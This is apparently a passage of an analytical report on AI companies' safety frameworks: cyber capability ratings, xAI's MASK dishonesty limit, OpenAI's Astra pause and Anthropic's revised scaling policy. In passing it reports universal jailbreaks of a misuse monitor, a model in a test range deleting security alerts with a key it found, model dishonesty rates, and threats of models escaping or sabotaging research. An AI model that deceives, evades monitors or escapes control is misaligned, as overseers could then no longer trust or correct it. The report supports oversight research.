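OpenAI had chosen three warning tests and set a passing score for each. One uses professional hacking puzzles, another uses real flaws in web applications, and the third, called Cyber Range, involves complete attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had each failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, although most of its results were close to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. The table gives the other results, including those from Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in.

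| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The large gains were in attacks on networks, but the model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a Cyber Range scenario, and the simulated networks had no defenders. It solved nothing in another Irregular test, which involves planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, matched or beat it in all three of Irregular's categories, though the software around the two models differed.

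OpenAI acknowledged that passing its three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It said it couldn't be certain that the model had High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions.

These safeguards had known weaknesses. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitoring system and found six complete universal jailbreaks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of the test requests when the institute allowed up to 200 tries. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its hired testers found were no reason to hold back the release, partly because other safeguards backed up the monitor. The company had therefore relied on judgement both in deciding that the model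 might be dangerous and in deciding that the protections were good enough.

The dispute is about a different set of safeguards, meant to protect against a misaligned model that might use its hacking skills against OpenAI's own systems. For High cybersecurity capability, the framework lists these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the fact. It conceded that this was not an adequate way to prevent harm for the purposes of the formal safeguards report.

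OpenAI answered that the rule didn't apply. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny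 an investigation.

The text of OpenAI's framework gives the company's position some support. The framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. In the risk column, the passage about a model escaping OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risks, so one can argue that this condition applies to the safeguards too.

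But the safeguards column contains no such condition, although it does limit the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added this condition there too if it had wanted it. Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims a developer can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a safeguards report, with evidence, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, instead of using the argument to explain why it didn't need a report.

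*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis published when the framework came out in April 2025, supported the critics' reading long before the dispute. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, although it qualifies this with "probably". So the critics have the better reading, but it is less obvious than some of them claim.

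Even if the rule did depend on long-range autonomy, OpenAI's position has a bigger problem than the wording, because the company said it had no robust test for such autonomy. It had relied instead on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The evidence it published was mixed. The model's failure on Irregular's many-stage attacks suggests that its autonomy was limited. But OpenAI also wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used the key to delete the alerts.

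OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model lacked this ability. A consistently cautious company would have applied the safeguards in both cases or, as the Midas Project argued, at least clarified the rule before the release.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

On 20 August 2025 xAI (2025) published a framework that set an unusually clear limit for deployment. A model's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks again in a setting that encourages a false answer. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and is asked whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

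Six days later xAI put out the documentation for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9%.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) said that this rate was worse than Grok 4's but did "not currently pose serious concerns", because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The card didn't mention the limit, although critics have often summarised this reasoning as a claim that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. xAI also wrote that it ran all but a few of the Grok 4 tests because people could use the model for general chat.

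xAI broke the limit as written in its framework, which makes no exception for coding models or for models that few people will chat with. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, made this point shortly after the release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, later complained in The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI was also trying to break the policy "quietly".

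xAI had a better defence available than the one it gave. Near the end of the framework, it says that for some types of release the expected benefits may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. A coding model could be such a type. But the example given there is a model released to trusted parties who would use it for defence, whereas xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 to business customers and through other companies' products. Nor did xAI weigh any benefits against the 71.9% in the card. If the clause does cover this release, it could cover almost any release, and the 50% limit is only a suggestion.

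The reason xAI gave is also odd, given that the company had adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. A coding model often works as an agent, running commands and editing files with little supervision. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk is, if anything, greater in such uses than in ordinary chat.

This doesn't mean that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because it measures whether a model will comply with a request to mislead, not whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The 50% limit is looser than it sounds, since evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. xAI said that Grok Code Fast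 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous skill it measured.

That makes it a useful case for judging whether a company follows its rules. xAI had chosen a numerical limit, and its own test showed that the model exceeded it, but the company still released the model. The breach was easy to see because nobody had to interpret the word "significant".

Some later results were close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, so it met the limit only when it reasoned first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) nonetheless rates the model's overall risk as low. According to Gallagher, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. In December 2025 xAI published a new version of its framework, designed to comply with the California law, and left the limit unchanged.

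### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical rating has a much harsher consequence than a High one. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard when it wrote the framework, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

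On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that early results were too strong to rule this out. A model is Critical in this area if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had another reason to worry, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that did not involve Astra. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also begun to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical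 security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

These steps were expensive, and no other case in this record slowed a developer's training as much. But smaller training runs continued, and so did some of the training and testing of Astra itself, under the new controls. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether those controls count as the Critical standard that had to be in place first. In its August announcement, OpenAI didn't say that they did, but it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the framework.

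OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the initial finding. By then it no longer qualified that finding, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". The extra protections included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it also planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first and then to more defenders.

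A reader of the 2025 framework would probably have expected a Critical finding to stop a model for much longer. OpenAI can reply that it stopped in order to build safeguards, and that it built them. The speed is still troubling, because the company designed the safeguards, decided how good they had to be and prepared to launch the model in the same few weeks.

### Why companies so often "cannot rule out" a capability

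Astra's Critical rating is unusual because OpenAI said outright that the model had the ability. More often, companies say they are "treating" a model as though it had reached the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI used that wording for the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology (*GPT-5.6 August update*).

This is partly because of how the tests work. A model that can't do the easier tasks in a warning test almost certainly can't do the dangerous thing, so a low score can show that it is below the threshold. But real attacks involve difficulties that the test leaves out, so a high score can't show that the model has reached the threshold. As models improve, they pass more of the tests, and their developers lose the evidence they used to show that a model was below the threshold.

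OpenAI still ruled out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex in one area, AI self-improvement. In one of the tests, models had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on it than its predecessor.

The frameworks also put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic's 2025 rule required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. It sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but people make the final decision using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

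In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

A company can also reuse most of the safeguards it built for one High model on the next, so rating a model High when it is unsure takes little extra work. Doing so puts safeguards in place before anyone has proof of danger, but it makes the ratings less informative. A model that barely passes the warning tests gets the same label as one that could certainly help a novice build a weapon, and the public may never learn when a company's models moved from the first kind to the second.

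When reaching a threshold would require a pause, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't reached it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said in a passage Gallagher quotes that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a company can much more easily call an uncertain test result a possible danger when it can add a filter and release the model than when it would have to stop work.

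## Why have companies weakened their pledges to pause?

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below their own threshold. The commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead with such models, but several companies added one to their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose policy many of the others had imitated, dropped its general promise to pause.

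### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic worked under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try quicker substitutes, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need these stronger measures only rarely.

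The table compares version 2.2 with the July 2026 revision of version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable | Carry out a company plan, and recommend stronger measures to the whole industry |
| Safeguards not ready | Substitutes first, then withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training | No general duty to stop, but a duty to delay in two situations |
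| A careless rival | Anthropic "might" lower its safeguards, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes higher if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too |
| Theft by states | Protection required at the top threshold for AI research | Protection recommended to the industry, with Anthropic promising research towards it |
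| Public record | Summaries of test results and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, but it can't yet match their precautions.

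Neither duty applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says worries it. Both duties also cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that helped a well-funded group design a new biological weapon wouldn't trigger a delay unless it could also automate or speed up research to that degree.

The changelog lists one later change to the rules on pausing. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when nothing requires it to, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This adds no commitment that outsiders could hold the company to, because Anthropic was always free to pause.

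Version 2.2 was less firm than its opening sentence suggested, because a footnote made an exception for when rivals were careless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces this exception to the 2023 policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to cases where any developer was passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle, and they point out that version 3.0 didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

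Still, under the old footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it decided that a rival posed a serious risk and then told the public how dangerous AI, including its own, had become. Under the new policy, it can stay at the lower level of safeguards without any such finding, although its Risk Reports are supposed to explain why going ahead is justified.

### Exceptions for competitors at other companies

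OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

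Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they do society little good unless everyone adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework had the same effect because it set its threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once a rival released something equally useful to attackers, Meta's model would no longer meet that threshold, and the company could go ahead without invoking an exception.

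OpenAI's version is the most careful of these, because two companies that each had to stay safer than the other could never lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards. But it sets no minimum standard. If one developer released a dangerous model with no safeguards at all, every other developer could cut its own to slightly more than nothing, as long as it judged the overall risk to be about the same.

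### The defence

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while others train and release models with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers will set the pace and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

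Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a much longer defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release. He argues that the old policy would soon have required something impossible. Its next level of safeguards was generally understood to include stopping state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

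In its announcement, Anthropic supports this with a report by RAND, a research organisation. RAND found that meeting its top security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. However, the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower, so the report supports Anthropic's argument a little less than it seems to.

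Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic found that it couldn't rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and thinks a company that paused then would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

There was pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic will find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report, because the company can now describe a high risk without having to pause.

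He thinks public targets can be useful. He says the old policy got many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which they probably wouldn't have done otherwise. That target was ambitious but achievable, and he wants the new roadmap to set similar goals. He compares this to running five kilometres, where people go faster when trying to beat their own record than when trying to beat the world record.

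### When a pause lowers the total risk

Whether the argument from competition is right depends on how far behind the rival is and what kind of harm is at stake. The figures below are invented. A careful company has a model without adequate safeguards, and using it carries a 2% chance of catastrophe over the next year. A less careful rival's model carries a 3% chance. The table shows the combined risk from both companies, ignoring the tiny chance of two catastrophes.

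| Situation | The careful company goes ahead | It pauses for a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is more than a year behind | 2% | 0% |
| The rival is level, and each model might escape its developer's control | 5% | 3% |
| The rival is level, and the same attackers could use either model | 3% | 3% |
| The rival is level, and doubles its own risk once it leads | 5% | 6% |

If attackers can choose between the models, they will choose the less protected one, so the pause only changes who leads. If the danger is that a model escapes control, each extra model adds its own chance of disaster, and a pause removes the pausing company's 2 points whatever the rival does. The pause increases the total risk only if it leads the rival to add more than 2 points, for example because the rival gains customers and researchers and cuts its testing to stay ahead.

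The argument is therefore much better for misuse than for loss of control. In the old footnote, Anthropic assumed that once a careless rival posed a serious risk, Anthropic itself would add little to it. That is true of misuse, because a weapon-maker who can already use the rival's chatbot gains little from a second one, but a second company that might lose control of its own model adds a substantial risk.

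To defend going ahead with a model that might escape, a company needs to show that its rivals would become more reckless if it stopped. Karnofsky comes closest to showing this when he says that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would treat a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". That is plausible, but they might seize the opportunity without taking bigger risks. A company already racing as fast as it could might have little room to become less cautious.

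The length of the pause matters too. A rival can do a lot with a year's head start, but not much with a month's.

### The criticism

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they argued that training runs cost so much that even a company founded for safety needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate promises that interfere with returns.

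They were right about the timing, since Anthropic dropped its promise when its leaders thought they might have to honour it within a couple of years. Karnofsky replies that he wanted to act well before that point, because a last-minute change would have sent a much worse signal. The evidence on motive is less clear. Karnofsky says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and thinks it is better for safety. But he also gives the damage to the company as one reason the old rule distorted its judgement, so there was certainly commercial pressure.

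Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, have complained of a "moving goalpost". A threshold is supposed to bind a company when it would rather not be bound. If the company can rewrite the threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't rely on it to predict what the company will do.

Karnofsky concedes part of this, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust, because one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Learning that this promise had always been open to revision does not much help anyone who planned around it.

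Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's revised policy but ended up mildly in favour of it. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led governments to act, whereas a Risk Report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk and defends going ahead won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They came to see the policy more favourably as they studied it, particularly because they think the roadmap and the Risk Reports add significant value and help make up for the lost promise. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

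That seems right about the old rule, which could have required a pause of several years. But instead of dropping the general duty to delay, Anthropic could have promised a delay of fixed length, say two months, whenever a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. By the end of 2026 it was voluntarily delaying its own work in a somewhat similar way.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

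In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, and within days the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

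Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went into the most detail, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He now thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

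But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to only one of his three steps on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Under his plan, the limits on speed would come first from coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government help, and then from agreements with countries such as China. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

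The other leaders said less about what they would do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, or for an exemption from antitrust rules, before addressing safety. Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed it. In these statements, none of them promised to slow down alone by a stated amount.

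Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive made the proposal. A leading company can benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors behind it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics also see the company's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy.

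Anthropic's next move is some evidence against that reading, because the company slowed only itself. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). This is the same division as in version 3.0, between a modest rule for Anthropic and a stricter one that it will accept only if everyone has to.

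Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors didn't appear to reject the safety measure. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August, when it found that Astra might be Critical. Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. A few weeks may not count as significant, so he could still be right, but companies can evidently pause briefly while their rivals keep going.

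### What would start, check and end a slowdown

People who want to pace the frontier disagree about what the phrase means. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean controlling when a country's developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing to go faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't. He adds that no one knows how to put any of this into practice.

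Each definition needs a different trigger, and the companies haven't agreed on one. A capability level would be the most natural choice, but Anthropic has already found its own threshold for automated research hard to pin down. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this problem by starting with every new frontier model, whether or not tests show that it is dangerous. This is much simpler to apply, but it makes the wait the same length for a worrying model as for a harmless one.

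The companies have made the most progress on verification. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, who could see whether a training run had stopped. It would be harder to tell whether progress had slowed, because a company could delay one large run while it improved its methods and added chips, then make up most of the lost time when the run began. Leaders would have to agree on whether to limit computing power, the release of models or the use of AI in research. Amodei also acknowledges that verifying compliance in authoritarian countries would be a serious challenge.

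The companies have said least about how a slowdown would end. Anthropic's waiting period ends after 14 days, and it planned for its training delay to last until January. It has not publicly tied either one to a result that its safety researchers must reach first. Under version 3.4, a delay that Anthropic begins because it is in the lead can end when a competitor catches up, even if nobody has made the model safer. Under the more definite version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause training if a model in progress matched one that needed ASL-3 security, and it could resume only when that security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient.

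## What counts as evaluating a model before release?

When a company says it evaluates its models before deployment, it hasn't said which version of a model it tests, or whether it tests before its own staff use the model or only before the public does. It also hasn't said how hard the testers try to make the model succeed, whether the safeguards are on, or what result would change the company's plans.

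Suppose a developer gives a nearly finished model to all its engineers in March. In April a team asks the model 50 questions about weapons, once each, and it refuses to answer most. The developer trains it further in May and releases it in June. The developer can truthfully say that it tested the model before release, but the tests provide very little evidence of what the released model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

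The frameworks only partly answer these questions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't detail its capability tests. Readers usually have to find those details in the system card, after the company has decided to release the model.

### Which version the company tests

Developers test saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Later training can add abilities or weaken refusals, so results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the final model.

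The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the flagship models of nine companies, with evidence up to early June. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the same version that went through their final round of safety tests. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, did the same but published no details of those tests.

Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. It also said that, under its framework, it considered Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship model. A company that classifies a model as an update can more easily rely on its tests of the previous model.

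Google had already done so in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 uses more computing power to reason before it answers. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

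The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, who wrote the group's account, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

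Google may have a reasonable defence. If it ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it tested the right model and its first answer was incomplete. Some of the jump in the score may also come from Deep Think's extra computing, since Gallagher compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think. But users get the model and the extra computing together, so a large gain from computing is still a material increase in performance.

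From the later results, Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode was below all of the critical levels. The model did reach a lower alert threshold in cybersecurity, though it performed significantly worse with Deep Think than without it. The public was therefore probably not in much danger that week, but people outside Google had no published evaluation of the new model to judge by at the time.

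### Before which use

Companies often deploy a model internally well before they release it. The Future of Life Institute calls internal deployment broad when many teams in the company have access to the model for normal use, not just a few teams that are testing or developing it.

Misuse is a smaller worry at this stage, because staff are less likely than strangers to ask the model for help making a weapon. The larger worry is what the model itself might do with access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI told the institute that strong hacking skills can remove an obstacle to escaping or sabotaging research, so a model that was inclined to do either and could work alone for long enough might succeed. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a developer can harm outsiders without releasing anything.

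OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The answer doesn't cover OpenAI's own tests, which may have come earlier. Still, the institute concluded that this period goes largely unassessed, and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use begins. One other company reported that it formally manages the risks of internal deployment, but with less stringent requirements than for public release.

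OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring instead. A strong reasoning model reviews what OpenAI's internal coding agents do, including their private reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. This can catch behaviour that no one thought to test for, but only once the agent already has access to the company's systems.

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. A separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows early testing but doesn't require it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its finding that Astra might be Critical partly on tests from the previous few days. Because the model was still unfinished, OpenAI could tighten its controls well before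 the release, which would not have been possible if it had waited until launch week to test.

### How much elicitation

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Testers can give it more time to reason, connect it to tools, improve their prompts, train it on similar tasks or let it try again. The EU's Code of Practice calls on its signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

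The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model succeeds in 5% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 79% |

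Companies differ in how many attempts they give a model at a test. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking puzzles for GPT-5.5, while Meta reported results for Muse Spark with from one to 30 attempts.

If a model scores 5% when a company tests it once on each task, someone who can make 20 attempts has a better than even chance of success. The company may say that the model is well below its threshold, but that claim is only meaningful if the company also says how many attempts it allowed and why a real attacker wouldn't make more.

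The right number of attempts to allow in an evaluation depends on how easily a user could notice a failure and try again. A hacker can often rerun an attack within minutes and see at once whether it worked, but a novice in a biology laboratory may need weeks to find out that the model's instructions were wrong, and can't easily try 20 versions.

However, the attempts may not be independent. Suppose a model always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95. It scores 5% whether it gets one attempt at each task or 20. Testers therefore need to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from a single-attempt score.

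In the second calculation, a model fails all 50 trials of a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only success rates above about 6%.

A score of zero doesn't show that the model can't do the task, or that a persistent attacker would fail. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 70% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the true rate down from 5.8% to 1%, testers would need 299 trials without a success, and to reach 0.1% they would need about 3,000.

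OpenAI ran each scenario in its Cyber Range test of GPT-5.5 16 times. If a model fails a scenario all 16 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. A company can reasonably argue that it has other evidence, such as failures on easier versions of the task, but it should say so explicitly. More trials wouldn't help if the testers had used poor prompts or left out an important tool, because the upper limit on the success rate applies only to the conditions they tested.

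### With safeguards on or off

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to help. To find out which, developers test a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also need to test the version with safeguards, because that is the one the public will use.

Meta reported Muse Spark's risk both with and without safeguards. Without them, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. With them, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Reporting both results is the most useful approach because it shows how much the lower rating depends on the safeguards. The result without safeguards also indicates the risk if someone later finds a reliable jailbreak.

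Someone with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model for a dangerous task. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, on biology and hacking to estimate the worst case. It didn't do this for GPT-5.5, and told the Future of Life Institute that testing a helpful-only version was appropriate for models whose weights it doesn't release. This is a sensible distinction as long as the weights of GPT-5.5 aren't stolen.

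Testers sometimes restrict what a model can do during an evaluation for safety reasons. Meta ran sensitive biology tests on isolated computers, without the outside tools an attacker would probably have, and described the results as a lower bound.

### What result would change the decision

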